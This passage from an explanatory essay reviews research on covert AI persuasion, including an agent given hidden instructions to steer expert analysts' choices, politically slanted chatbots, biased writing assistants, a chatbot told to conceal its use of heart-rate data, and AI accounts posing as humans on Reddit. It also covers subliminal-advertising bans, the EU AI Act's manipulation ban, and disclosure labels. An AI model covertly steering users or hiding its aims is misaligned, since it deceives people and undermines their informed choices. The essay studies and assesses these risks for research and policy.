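### What this says about the danger

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments "likely overstate the persuasive risk AI poses to democracies", because a chatbot cannot force anyone into a debate. Kalla, one of those colleagues, had also co-written the March 2026 warning, in the comparison with campaign advertisements, that newer models are a potential threat to democratic societies. The two findings are compatible because the earlier experiments measured what happens to people who have the conversation, while the later one measured what happens when users make most of the decisions about what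 to discuss.

Experience in the 2026 US midterm elections fits the less alarming view. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one campaign that used AI chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. Out of 100,000 voters, that would be 1,700 replies and at most 340 long conversations. Even if all 1,700 had changed their minds at the same rate as people in the open conversation, that would be about 360 people, or roughly one in 280 of the voters targeted. Campaigns also used the texts to hear from more voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, so persuasion was not always the aim.

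The rest of Tadepalli's evidence is less convincing. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans spent about 90% of that, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. But advertisements are weak evidence about conversations, and polling errors could easily hide a one-point effect. Tadepalli also notes that none of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject reached a real audience. However, OpenAI could report only the operations it had caught, and those may have been the clumsy ones.

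Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them, and that it costs money. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The saving is limited, even though the arguments themselves cost almost nothing.

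All this applies to outsiders who have to find an audience. A company that runs a popular chatbot already has one, and could slant its answers at almost no extra cost. A shift of 1 percentage point would then matter, since it is at least as large as the usual estimate for the effect of political advertising. The confidence interval includes both a shift of that size and no shift.

Exposure may also grow as people bring more political questions to chatbots. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026, NPR) reports that millions of Americans use chatbots for election information and that some chatbots recommend candidates. Someone who asks how to vote has already raised the subject, so if the researchers had studied voters in the week before an election, they might have found many more occasions for covert argument than a single economic policy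 provided.

We learn even less from the eight weeks about shopping, where the user's request itself gives the chatbot an opportunity to persuade. We also don't learn much about AI companions. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their persuaders and participants were strangers, whereas messages within an existing relationship can be unusually effective. A companion that someone has confided in for a year certainly has more chances to persuade them, and might be more persuasive each time.

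It is also unclear how much the effect would build up over years of use. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's average effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of its original size. In the invented town, the daily sentence changes the mind of one of its 5,000 readers each day. If 14% of those changes lasted, a year of sentences would leave about 50 lasting converts, or 1% of the readers, and the next year would add another 1%. But readers may stop responding to an argument after hearing it a few times, in which case the total would hardly grow after the first months.

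In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, Linch agrees that AI probably does not yet out-persuade professionals outside the laboratory. Linch's later essay, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), argues that AI could soon exceed the best humans and that people concerned with AI safety should take that possibility much more seriously. Better arguments alone would not help a chatbot persuade users who never mention the subject. But Linch's definition of persuasion also includes capturing attention and building relationships, and an AI that became better at those would increase people's exposure to it.

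## Assistants with an undisclosed leaning

The stealth chatbot could argue only when its users brought up the policy, whereas an AI agent that helps someone do a job can influence every step of the work. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that such agents write the code and do the calculations while the human expert makes the important decisions. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) tested that assumption in a randomised experiment. Fifty specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect, analysed a dataset with Anthropic's own agent, Claude Code.

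They had to advise an invented farming cooperative on whether to expand or close a subsidised advisory service. The board wanted the service to raise productivity by about 3% to 4%, but it had not said how to measure productivity. The analysts therefore faced four decisions before they reached a recommendation, and both options were defensible each time:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
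|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method | Compare changes over time between farms that joined and farms that did not | Compare the farms' levels of productivity, with statistical adjustments |
| Farms covered | Those that had joined the service | All the cooperative's members |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms that produce more count for more |

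For each of these decisions, and for the recommendation itself, a coin flip determined which side the agent would favour. According to Cornelißen's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue for it honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted that side. Nobody told the analysts about the coin flips.

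### What the analysts chose

On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's side 86% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The registered measure of this effect is the gap between how often people chose an option when the agent favoured it and how often they chose it when the agent favoured the other one. That gap was 72 percentage points, which is the same result in another form:

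86% − 14% = 72 points

The agent's lean had a smaller effect on the final recommendation, 17 points (p = 0.069). If the lean did nothing, a difference that large would occur about 7% of the time, which misses the usual 5% standard. The lean was also associated with a 23-point increase in the share of people whose recommendation conflicted with their own estimate, but that result was not significant either (p = 0.110). With only about 25 people on each side, a simple comparison has a margin of error of nearly 28 points, so neither result rules out a large effect.

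Cornelißen notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The late registration hardly matters for an effect of 72 points, but it would be a reason to doubt a borderline result.

The agent could also influence the recommendation without arguing for it. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), explains that each analytical choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points. Suppose that yield per hectare gives a gain of 6% and yield per unit of cost gives 2%. An agent that persuades the analyst to use one of these measures largely determines whether the service passes the board's test.

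An exploratory analysis, separate from the registered results, supports this explanation. The agent's four analytical leans alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or close the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. But the four coin flips that set the leans have 16 possible combinations, and the experiment had only 50 people, so a larger study would need to confirm the figure.

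### How the analysts explained their choices

Afterwards, 77% of participants repeated the agent's arguments when they justified their choices, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. When asked whose recommendation it was, 52% rated it as more their own than the agent's. Cornelißen adds that nobody suspected that someone had assigned the agent its views, and that people who always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

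新智元 reports that Alex Imas of Google DeepMind likened the result to subliminal manipulation. But the analysts could read every argument, and they later remembered most of their decisions accurately. The coin flips were hidden from them, but it is less clear whether they failed to notice the agent's influence.

The 15% figure is weak evidence that they did. People asked to justify a statistical method normally give reasons for it rather than say who suggested it, so an analyst could leave out the agent while knowing where the idea came from. Nearly half the participants also did not call the recommendation more their own than the agent's. It would have been more informative to ask participants, for each decision, what they thought they would have chosen without the agent.

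People may not know how much an assistant has influenced them. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. An article in The Transmitter describes a similar problem without AI. Researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with altered prices, which swayed the estate agents as much as the students. The students admitted this, while most of the estate agents denied it and credited their professional judgement.

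### Steering or reasonable deference

One can defend what the analysts did, since the agent gave honest arguments for a defensible option and someone with no strong view loses little by accepting it. According to Cornelißen, in 77% of decisions the agent stated its side before the participant had taken one. In 39%, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The 86% may therefore partly reflect indifference, like the choice between tea and water in the thirst experiments.

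The agent also seemed to do good work. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious flaws in 6% of the analyses done with the agent (about 3 people out of 50) and 55% of those done without it (about 6 out of 11). It also reports that the agent's users finished in a median of 65 minutes instead of 90. The 11 people had chosen to work without the agent, so they may have differed from the others in skill or in how they worked.

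Other evidence is less favourable to delegation. Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, describe 20 professionals who took a company's data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more work to the agent completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts among them more often slowed down to check the agent's work.

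Indifference also cannot explain how analysts who already had an opinion responded to the agent. When it disagreed with them, 60% switched sides, 53 percentage points more than when it agreed. This result probably rests on few cases, about 46 of the 200 decisions if it covers only those on which the agent did not speak first.

It makes sense to follow an adviser's preference if it reflects the adviser's knowledge. Here a coin flip decided the preference, and the analysts could not find that out. The agent also seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, but it did give real reasons for its own, so this was not clearly manipulation by Klenk's definition.

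A further experiment could test whether analysts defer to the agent or are persuaded by its arguments, by telling some of them that a coin toss decided which side it took. If those analysts followed the agent just as often, its arguments would be the main influence, but if they stopped following it, they had probably been relying on its supposed judgement.

An experiment with deliberately bad advice is a much clearer case of steering. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a study in which Sahand Sabour and colleagues had 233 people consult AI advisers about everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three worse ones, and two of the three advisers secretly promoted a worse one. Those two advisers shifted preferences towards the worse options by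 up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. In the financial decisions, 86.8% and 78.9% of participants still called them helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser.

Good and bad advisers can therefore leave users with much the same impression of their advice. Whether users' trust is justified depends on facts about the adviser that users cannot see.

Deference that is reasonable for one analyst can also cause problems for a whole profession. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned lean, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, according to Cornelißen. Suppose that many teams use this agent and follow it on 86% of decisions, as the participants did. If each decision is independent, the share of teams that make all four analytical choices its way is:

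0.86⁴ ≈ 55%

If the teams had picked at random, only about 6% would have made the same four choices. Someone reading their reports might take the agreement as independent confirmation, when much of it came from one model. The estimate probably overstates the effect in everyday use, because the agent in the experiment was told to argue for a side. The researchers suggest that agents could instead present the best case for each option or ask for the user's view first.

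### Politically biased chatbots

*Just a few chats with a biased AI* (Petrova, 2025) describes an experiment by Jillian Fisher and colleagues on political topics that most participants knew little about. The researchers randomly assigned 299 American Democrats and Republicans to a neutral, liberal or conservative chatbot. They biased the chatbots by secretly adding an instruction to everything the user typed, such as "Respond as a radical left U.S. Democrat."

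Participants first gave their opinions on subjects such as covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is harder to end) and the Lacey Act of 1900 (an American law on wildlife trade). They then discussed the subject with a chatbot and gave their opinions again. People who talked to a biased chatbot were more likely to move towards its side than people who talked to the neutral one. The effect appeared among both Democrats and Republicans, though it was smaller for Republicans on conservative subjects, probably because they already supported the conservative side.

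In a second task, participants acted as a mayor and divided a budget between public safety, education, veterans and welfare. They discussed their first attempt with the chatbot and revised it. The effect was stronger than in the first task. For example, Democrats who used the conservative chatbot cut education and gave more to veterans and public safety, while Republicans who used the liberal one gave more to education and welfare. These changes are harder to explain as people just learning about an unfamiliar subject, but no real money was at stake.

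The conservative chatbot framed the issue in terms of security and protecting citizens, and the liberal one in terms of fairness and support for the vulnerable. The biased chatbots did not use persuasion techniques such as appeals to authority more often than the neutral one. A user who saw only one of these conversations would have had nothing to compare its framing with.

About half the people who had a biased chatbot correctly called it biased afterwards, yet it influenced them as much as it influenced the others. This comparison was not randomised, and people may have noticed the bias because their chatbot pushed especially hard, which could hide a protective effect of noticing. The groups were also small. If about 100 people noticed and 100 did not, the margin of error for the difference between them is about 0.28 standard deviations.

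Participants who said they knew more about AI were slightly less affected. Randomly assigning a warning gives better evidence about what protects people, and the warning DiGiuseppe and Robison tested did help. But it came from outside the conversation and told people which way the AI leaned, so it gave them more to act on than a vague suspicion would.

### Biased writing assistants

A writing assistant can slant what its user writes. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an AI assistant that suggested how to continue and secretly favoured one side. The assistant influenced both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

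The effect on the posts is unsurprising, since accepting a suggestion saves typing. The survey result matters more because participants answered without the assistant's suggestions. However, they may have wanted to stay consistent with the posts they had just written, and a survey given immediately afterwards cannot show whether the change lasts.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found the same kind of shift on other topics, including the death penalty, in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Most participants did not notice the assistant's bias or its influence on them. Similar suggestions shown as ordinary text had a weaker effect, so reading the arguments does not fully explain the result. Warning people about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the shift. The second team's result supports the first, but Jakesch was on both teams, and a replication by unconnected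 researchers would be stronger evidence.

### A chatbot that read heart rates

A chatbot can also conceal information it has about the user. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes, in which a chatbot argued against an opinion they held. In two of them, the chatbot received the measurements and instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals.

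The participants learned halfway through that the chatbot could read their signals. Before that, they rated its persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it did not. This difference of 1.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17) is the study's best evidence about hidden sensing, but it measures how persuasive people found the chatbot, not whether they changed their minds.

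For changes of mind, the main figure is an odds ratio. People moved at least one point towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without it. The odds are the number of conversations in which they moved divided by the number in which they did not:

(25 / 22) / (12 / 34) ≈ 3.2

Wei and colleagues' model gives a ratio of 3.20, with an interval from 1.50 to 6.80. The table shows how wide that is if 26% of people move without sensing:

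| Odds ratio | Share who move with sensing |
|---|---|
| 1.50 | 35% |
| 3.20 | 53% |
| 6.80 | 71% |

The data are therefore compatible with an increase of anywhere from 9 to 45 percentage points. People moved in 25 of the conversations with sensing. If they had stayed put in four or five of those, the interval would probably have included 1, the value for no effect. The 3.20 also combines conversations from before and after the participants learned about the sensing, so it does not measure the effect of *hidden* sensing.

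After people learned about the sensing, its advantage in rated persuasiveness fell from 1.42 points to 0.33, but its effect on their opinions did not clearly change. The conversations after the disclosure always came last, so the effect of the disclosure can't be separated from the effect of time.

It is also uncertain whether the bodily signals mattered. Turning sensing on gave the chatbot both the measurements and the instructions to adapt, and it then asked fewer questions. About 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% without sensing. People may have found a chatbot that made statements more persuasive than one that asked questions. A fairer control would give the chatbot the same instructions but somebody else's heart rate. If it were just as persuasive, it would not have needed the user's own signals.

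## Laws against hidden influence, from the 1958 broadcasting bans to the EU AI Act

Broadcasters and lawmakers have seldom waited for good experiments before acting against hidden influence. In June 1958, while Vicary's popcorn claim was still causing alarm, the American television networks and the National Association of Broadcasters, the industry's trade body, banned subliminal advertising. The main public test by then, the Canadian "Phone now" broadcast, had failed. DeFleur and Petranoff published the Indiana television test the following year, and nobody pooled the laboratory experiments until 1996.

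### Rules for broadcasters

The 1958 ban was an industry rule in the association's code, which barred television stations from sending viewers messages below the threshold of normal awareness. A station that broke the code risked losing the association's seal of approval, but not its licence. Representative James Wright of Texas introduced a bill against devices that advertise by making an impression on the subconscious mind, and other members introduced similar bills, but Congress passed none of them. The networks were already refusing such advertisements, so a law would have changed little.

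In 1958, the trade body for British advertising agencies also banned its members from using subliminal advertising. Parliament put a ban into the Television Act 1964, and the Communications Act 2003 has similar wording. British broadcasters may not use techniques that "exploit the possibility" of influencing people's minds without their being fully aware of it, so nobody has to show that a message influenced anyone. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* describes a similar rule in the EU's directive on audiovisual media, whose Article 9 bans subliminal techniques in advertising.

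The FCC left the matter to broadcasters until the 1973 Christmas season, when a television commercial for a board game flashed the words "Get it". In January 1974 the agency announced that subliminal techniques were contrary to the public interest. "Whether effective or not," it wrote, "such broadcasts clearly are intended to be deceptive." This was a policy statement, not a formal rule, but the FCC applied it in 1987 when it admonished a Dallas radio station for broadcasting hidden anti-smoking messages.

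The policy was harder to apply in 2000. A Republican advertisement about Al Gore's prescription drug plan showed the word "RATS", part of "bureaucrats", for a thirtieth of a second. Two senators complained, and the FCC wrote to more than 200 television stations. Most stations that had aired the advertisement replied that they had not noticed the word. The FCC closed its inquiry in 2001 without punishing anyone.

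### Banning an attempt that may not work

The FCC's reason for its policy does not depend on evidence from psychology. Someone who hides a message from an audience wants something from them and has decided not to ask openly. One can think this wrong even if the message fails, just as a letter meant to swindle a pensioner is wrong even if the pensioner throws it away.

There are also practical reasons for a ban. People who don't notice a message can't complain about it, so a regulator who waited for complaints might wait a long time. Small effects are also expensive to prove, and no regulator could run an experiment on hundreds of people for every suspicious advertisement. A ban on flashed words hardly burdens honest advertisers, because they can show the same words for long enough to read.

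Hidden flashes have few honest uses, so banning them prevents little of value. That argument doesn't carry over to chatbots, because advice that leans to one side is part of ordinary conversation. A law against every attempt to influence people without their full awareness would cover shop assistants, charities and many novelists. A ban may also make a technique look more powerful than it is, since people can reasonably assume that nobody would outlaw a technique that had no effect.

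So a law on AI has to draw a line somewhere else, and the EU drew it mainly at harm.

### What the AI Act prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, is a ban on harmful manipulation. The European Commission (2025), in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices*, divides it into four conditions, all of which must hold:

| Condition | What it requires | Does anyone have to show an effect? |
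|---|---|---|
| Supply or use | Someone puts an AI system on the market, into service or to use | No |
| Technique | The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Partly, since a subliminal technique must be capable of influencing behaviour |
| Distortion | The aim or effect is to materially distort behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | A likely effect is enough |
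| Harm | The resulting decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Likely harm is enough |

The Act does not define any of the three kinds of technique. The Commission treats a technique as purposefully manipulative if it is designed, or objectively aims, to influence people in ways that undermine their free choice, for instance by exploiting cognitive biases. Such a technique can be visible, because the ban also covers people who know about an influence but can't resist it. No human has to intend the manipulation, since an AI system may learn it in training. A deceptive technique presents false or misleading information. A chatbot's ordinary factual errors usually don't count if the provider has warned users about them and taken suitable precautions.

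Material distortion means more than a minor influence. The Commission considers a decision informed only if the person understands the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect the person's own behaviour. Few people could meet that standard with any chatbot. But the ban applies only if the technique appreciably reduces people's ability to make an informed decision. Authorities normally judge this by the technique's likely effect on an average member of the group concerned.

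The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Whether it is significant depends on how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The Commission's example of a harmless case is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, much like the use that got the Dallas radio station into trouble.

### How much effect somebody has to prove

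The wording leaves it unclear whether a failed attempt is banned. The ban covers techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, which suggests that a failed attempt could count. But the same sentence also requires that the technique cause people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, which seems to mean that it must have worked.

According to the Commission, the effects need not have fully materialised. Existing scientific knowledge and what is known about the system's influence in real life must give enough indication that the effects are likely or that the system is capable of producing them. There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the decision and from the decision to the harm. Experiments on persuasion are therefore relevant to the AI Act in a way they never were to the FCC's policy.

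An AI system that flashed "Eat popcorn" at cinema audiences would probably be outside Article 5, because buying popcorn isn't a significant harm and the research gives little reason to expect the message to distort people's behaviour much. The same flash in a television advertisement would still break the EU's broadcasting rule, whether or not it worked.

The bookshop chatbot that talked up sponsored books comes closer, because it was instructed to steer people and did. But the worst outcome for anyone was a less suitable free e-book. The European Commission points out that EU consumer law has no threshold of significant harm, so a real shop that did this would face more legal risk under the directive on unfair commercial practices than under Article 5. The risk under Article 5 would be much greater if the chatbot sold loans or pensions.

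Political persuasion fits the conditions worst. Suppose a popular chatbot covertly shifted opinion on a policy by 1 percentage point, the estimate from the eight-week experiment. That average could mean that everyone moved very slightly, which is a minor influence, or that one person in a hundred changed sides, which is a decision that person would not otherwise have made. The number of people affected counts towards the significance of the harm, but the Commission also wants the effects on individuals to be material and significant.

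The Commission is less careful about science when it lists examples of subliminal techniques. One is a stimulus "entirely undetectable by the human senses under normal conditions", but the experiments with colour words suggest that a subliminal stimulus has an effect only if people can detect it at least by guessing. Other writers on AI have the same weakness. Replication Index's *Is Subliminal Manipulation Really the Threat?* (2026) criticises ethical guidelines for AI negotiation agents, published this year, for citing Bargh's 1996 paper as support for concerns about unconscious influence. That paper includes the slow-walking experiment, which later failed to replicate.

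### Amendments and enforcement

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, the amendments delayed some rules for high-risk systems and added two prohibited practices, but withdrew nothing already in force. The ban on harmful manipulation therefore still stands.

Breaking the ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because these are the Act's highest fines, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly. Authorities have been able to enforce the bans since 2 August 2025. About a year after the bans took effect, however, the Future of Privacy Forum said in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* that it knew of no announced action under any of them. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026), a less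 authoritative source, still reported no formal enforcement shortly before the July amendments. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle how much proof of effect the ban requires.

### Two definitions of a subliminal technique

The first drafts of Article 5(1)(a) covered only "subliminal techniques", without defining them. In *What Is a Subliminal Technique?*, Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues (2023) compared two definitions. On the narrow definition, a technique is subliminal if it aims to influence people through a stimulus they remain unaware of. On the broad definition, the stimulus can be in plain sight, as long as the person will probably remain unaware of the attempt to influence them, how it works, or its effect on their decisions, values or beliefs.

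| | A word flashed too fast to read | A chatbot's slanted advice |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow definition | Subliminal | Not subliminal, since the user reads every word |
| Broad definition | Subliminal | Subliminal, if users are likely to miss the slant, how it works or its effect on them |

Bermúdez and colleagues object that the narrow definition omits most of what worries people about AI. They mention a 2014 experiment in which changing the order of search results shifted voting preferences by more than 20%, and Uber's practice of telling drivers who were about to stop work that they were only a few dollars short of an arbitrary target. Neither involves anything invisible. The narrow definition is also hard to apply, because a flash that one person misses may be visible to another, or to the same person when less tired. A law based on this definition would also focus on an influence that is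 weak at best.

The narrow definition at least gives experimenters something definite to test. The broad one arguably covers far too much. Hardly anyone knows exactly how a good advertisement influences them, so the broad definition's second clause alone could make most advertising subliminal. Klenk raised a similar problem with defining manipulation as hidden influence.

Bermúdez and colleagues reply that many AI systems, such as those for compressing video, don't try to influence decisions at all. They add that a "technique" must produce unawareness predictably, not just occasionally, and that the Act prohibits only techniques that distort behaviour harmfully. The last reply is the strongest, but if distortion and harm separate the forbidden cases from the innocent ones, calling a technique subliminal adds little. The broad definition also needs reliable measures of all three kinds of unawareness,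 which Bermúdez and colleagues acknowledge researchers still have to develop. In the bookshop, it was unclear even how many shoppers had noticed the steering.

In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) prefer the broad definition but, like Klenk, warn against tying manipulation too closely to secrecy. The final Act partly addresses this concern by covering manipulative and deceptive techniques as well as subliminal ones, so slanted advice can fall under the ban without being classed as subliminal. The Commission nevertheless describes subliminal techniques in almost the same three clauses as the broad definition, though most of its examples are stimuli that people can't consciously perceive.

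### An AI label and a statement of intent

Disclosure rules are milder than bans and don't require proof of harm. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. Providers must also mark AI-generated content in a form that software can read. Those with systems already on the market got until 2 December to comply with the marking rule, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

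A week before the duty to inform people took effect, the researchers behind *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested whether a label of this kind protects anyone. Their preregistered experiment randomly assigned 1,500 people in Britain to three groups. Everyone rated a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged between two and six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for it, and rated it again. The chatbot had instructions to persuade with facts and not to reveal its goal. It did not know which group a person was in, so only the notices differed:

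| What people saw | Number of people | Average shift towards the policy |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | 509 | 12.6 points |
| A label saying that the chatbot was an AI | 494 | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 497 | 6.3 points |

The AI label made practically no difference. After adjustment for people's earlier views, the first two groups differed by 0.06 points, and the researchers could rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. The statement of intent reduced the shift by about half, or 6.8 points, compared with the label alone (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3).

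Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it, but it gave them no new information. In all three groups, 98% to 99% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI, and almost 30% of those who had seen no label wrongly remembered one. An AI label would have been much more informative on r/ChangeMyView, though nobody tested one there.

Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that telling people they are talking to an AI doesn't stop them from becoming attached to it, and may even deepen their trust. The British experiment partly supports the first claim, because the label didn't make people feel noticeably colder towards the chatbot. It doesn't support the second, because any increase in warmth was also small. But Krook is concerned with relationships that develop over months, and a few messages about a policy are a poor test of those.

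Before the chat, some people had to spend at least ten seconds on a statement of intent, which named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions and revealed that it would not admit to persuading them. A banner repeated the warning throughout the chat. Compared with people who saw no notice, they argued back more in their heads and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they did not leave early and wrote slightly more messages.

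Some of the reduction may come from underreporting, because people who have just read that a chatbot is meant to change their opinion may not like to admit that it did. The effect might also fade after people have seen the same warning many times. A real campaign could lie about its purpose, so the researchers want such statements to be binding and open to inspection.

Disclosure also has a drawback for honest persuaders. People who saw the statement of intent thought the campaign's methods were less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties against it. A health department that used a chatbot to encourage vaccination might well get the same reaction, even if everything the chatbot said was true.

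### Why labels did less in the bookshop

In the e-book experiment, a warning and a "Sponsored" label had no clear effect on which books people chose. The warning told shoppers that the chatbot would promote some products, so it disclosed at least part of the chatbot's purpose. This makes it hard to explain the result by saying that the shoppers, unlike people who saw the British notice, were not told about an attempt to influence them.

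The two results may also differ less than they seem to. The bookshop's labels could have removed between none and almost half of the persuasion effect. By similar rough arithmetic, the statement of intent removed between 34% and 71% of the British chatbot's effect. A true reduction of about 40% would fit both experiments.

The difference, if real, may be due to how much detail the notices gave. Shoppers learned that the chatbot would promote certain books, but not that it would make the other books sound dull. The British participants read the actual instructions, and they could draw on their own knowledge of a policy when they argued back. A shopper who distrusted the description of an unfamiliar novel had little else to go on, since knowing that the chatbot was biased didn't reveal what it had left out.

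The two groups also had different things to decide. A person can respond to a biased argument by keeping their old opinion, but every shopper had to choose a book, and a sponsored one might still suit them. Researchers could separate these explanations by showing some shoppers the chatbot's full instructions and giving others the catalogue's descriptions next to the chatbot's. If the instructions alone halved the effect, vague warnings were the problem. If only the extra descriptions helped, a shop wanting to protect its customers would have to give them better information about the other books.

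## What the cases share and what evidence a claim of hidden influence needs

Vicary's popcorn claim is a tempting reason to doubt that AI can steer people without their noticing. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. The most famous claim of hidden influence was inflated.
2. Claims about covert AI persuasion resemble it.
3. Claims about covert AI persuasion therefore deserve the same doubt.

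The first premise is well supported, because Vicary is on record admitting that he had too few data to mean anything. According to a timeline in Scientific American, he also admitted faking the study, but the argument doesn't require that. Still, his claim is famous partly because it was discredited, and we can't infer from one discredited claim how often such claims are wrong. Most of the argument depends on the second premise.

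### How far the resemblance goes

Vicary was selling the technique he announced, and some of the boldest predictions about AI persuasion also come from people who sell AI. Tadepalli quotes Sam Altman, who in 2023 expected "superhuman persuasion" well before AI was superhuman at general intelligence. This October Elon Musk predicted that "super persuasive super intelligences" would overwhelm many people, perhaps including himself. A company can also have reasons to sound harmless, especially to regulators. Vicary made both kinds of claim within four months, announcing a 57.5% rise in September and telling officials in January that the technique was "a very weak persuader."

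In both periods, striking figures spread more widely than the details of how they were obtained, and the public was alarmed. People also can't establish whether something influenced them just by examining their own minds. Users of mislabelled self-help tapes felt improvements that their test scores did not confirm, and many of the bookshop's customers reported no bias in a chatbot that was promoting certain books.

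The cases differ in their evidence. A chatbot's message is readable, so there is no doubt that people can see it. A chatbot can also do two things that a slide flashed over a film cannot. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that it can adjust its approach to each reply and spread its persuasion over a long series of small steps.

Researchers have also tested AI persuasion far better than Vicary tested his projector. Simon describes an experiment in which more than 42,000 people in Britain discussed politics with 19 language models, and their views moved by about 10 points out of 100 on average. Salvi and colleagues fixed their predictions for the bookshop study in advance and reported that several failed, whereas Vicary's announcement included no predictions that could have failed in this way. The failed predictions included that labels would reduce persuasion, that chatbots would make people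 keep their books more often, and that people would stand by their choices after learning the truth.

A little arithmetic shows how much doubt the precedent justifies. Suppose someone concludes from the history of the subject that only one striking claim in ten is true. A press conference without data is about as likely for a false claim as for a true one, so it leaves the probability at 10%. A sound experiment with 80% power would detect 8 of the 10 true claims in every 100 and, by luck, would also support about 4.5 of the 90 false ones:

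8 / (8 + 4.5) = 64%

A second, independent success would raise the probability that the claim is true to about 97%. But if the design is so poor that 40% of false claims pass, a single success raises it only to 18%. The precedent is therefore a good reason to ask for data before believing a claim, but a much weaker reason to reject good data.

### Why a failed flash says little about a chatbot

Flashed words probably do little because the signal is weak, fades quickly and can't carry an argument. None of these limits applies to a paragraph that someone reads and remembers. Replication Index suggests that an AI negotiator wouldn't need subliminal tricks, since it could openly describe an offer as scarce or prestigious. People who pay extra for an Apple product because they think the brand is cool are aware of the message, and it still influences them.

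The same caution applies to successes. One open conversation with an AI moved opinions by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of covert argument moved them by about one. People who dismiss chatbots because of Vicary and people who expect covert arguments to work as well as open ones both wrongly assume that a result for one kind of influence carries over to another.

The same errors, such as bad comparisons and weak measures of awareness, can mislead a researcher whether the influence comes from a projector or a language model.

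### Standards for a claim

A claim of hidden influence should come with a public method and, where privacy allows, public data. The Advertising Research Foundation couldn't examine Vicary's result because it never received the figures. Critics of the Reddit experiment could work out how much the deleted posts might matter because the draft gave the numbers. Readers can spot the doubtful minus sign only because Trappey printed every effect size.

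A test of hidden influence should compare groups that differ only in whether they were exposed to it. The writer Wilson Bryan Key claimed that 80% of people in his research preferred one of four rums because an advertisement contained the words "u buy", printed backwards. Vokey and Read found that more ordinary differences could explain the preference. That rum was the only one labelled "extra special" and the only one shown in a brandy snifter, and it was darker and came in a larger bottle. To test his claim, Key needed to show other people the same picture without the hidden words.

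That control would show whether the influence works, but testing whether *hiding* it matters requires another group that receives the same influence with the hidden part disclosed. The experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) come close to the test that was missing on Reddit. Everyone exchanged messages with an AI that argued against their opinion, but some people thought they were talking to a human. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, apparently because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and were persuaded more. If the same happens on r/ChangeMyView, posing as humans made the AI accounts *less* persuasive. That is uncertain, since Tomaino's participants discussed matters such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening.

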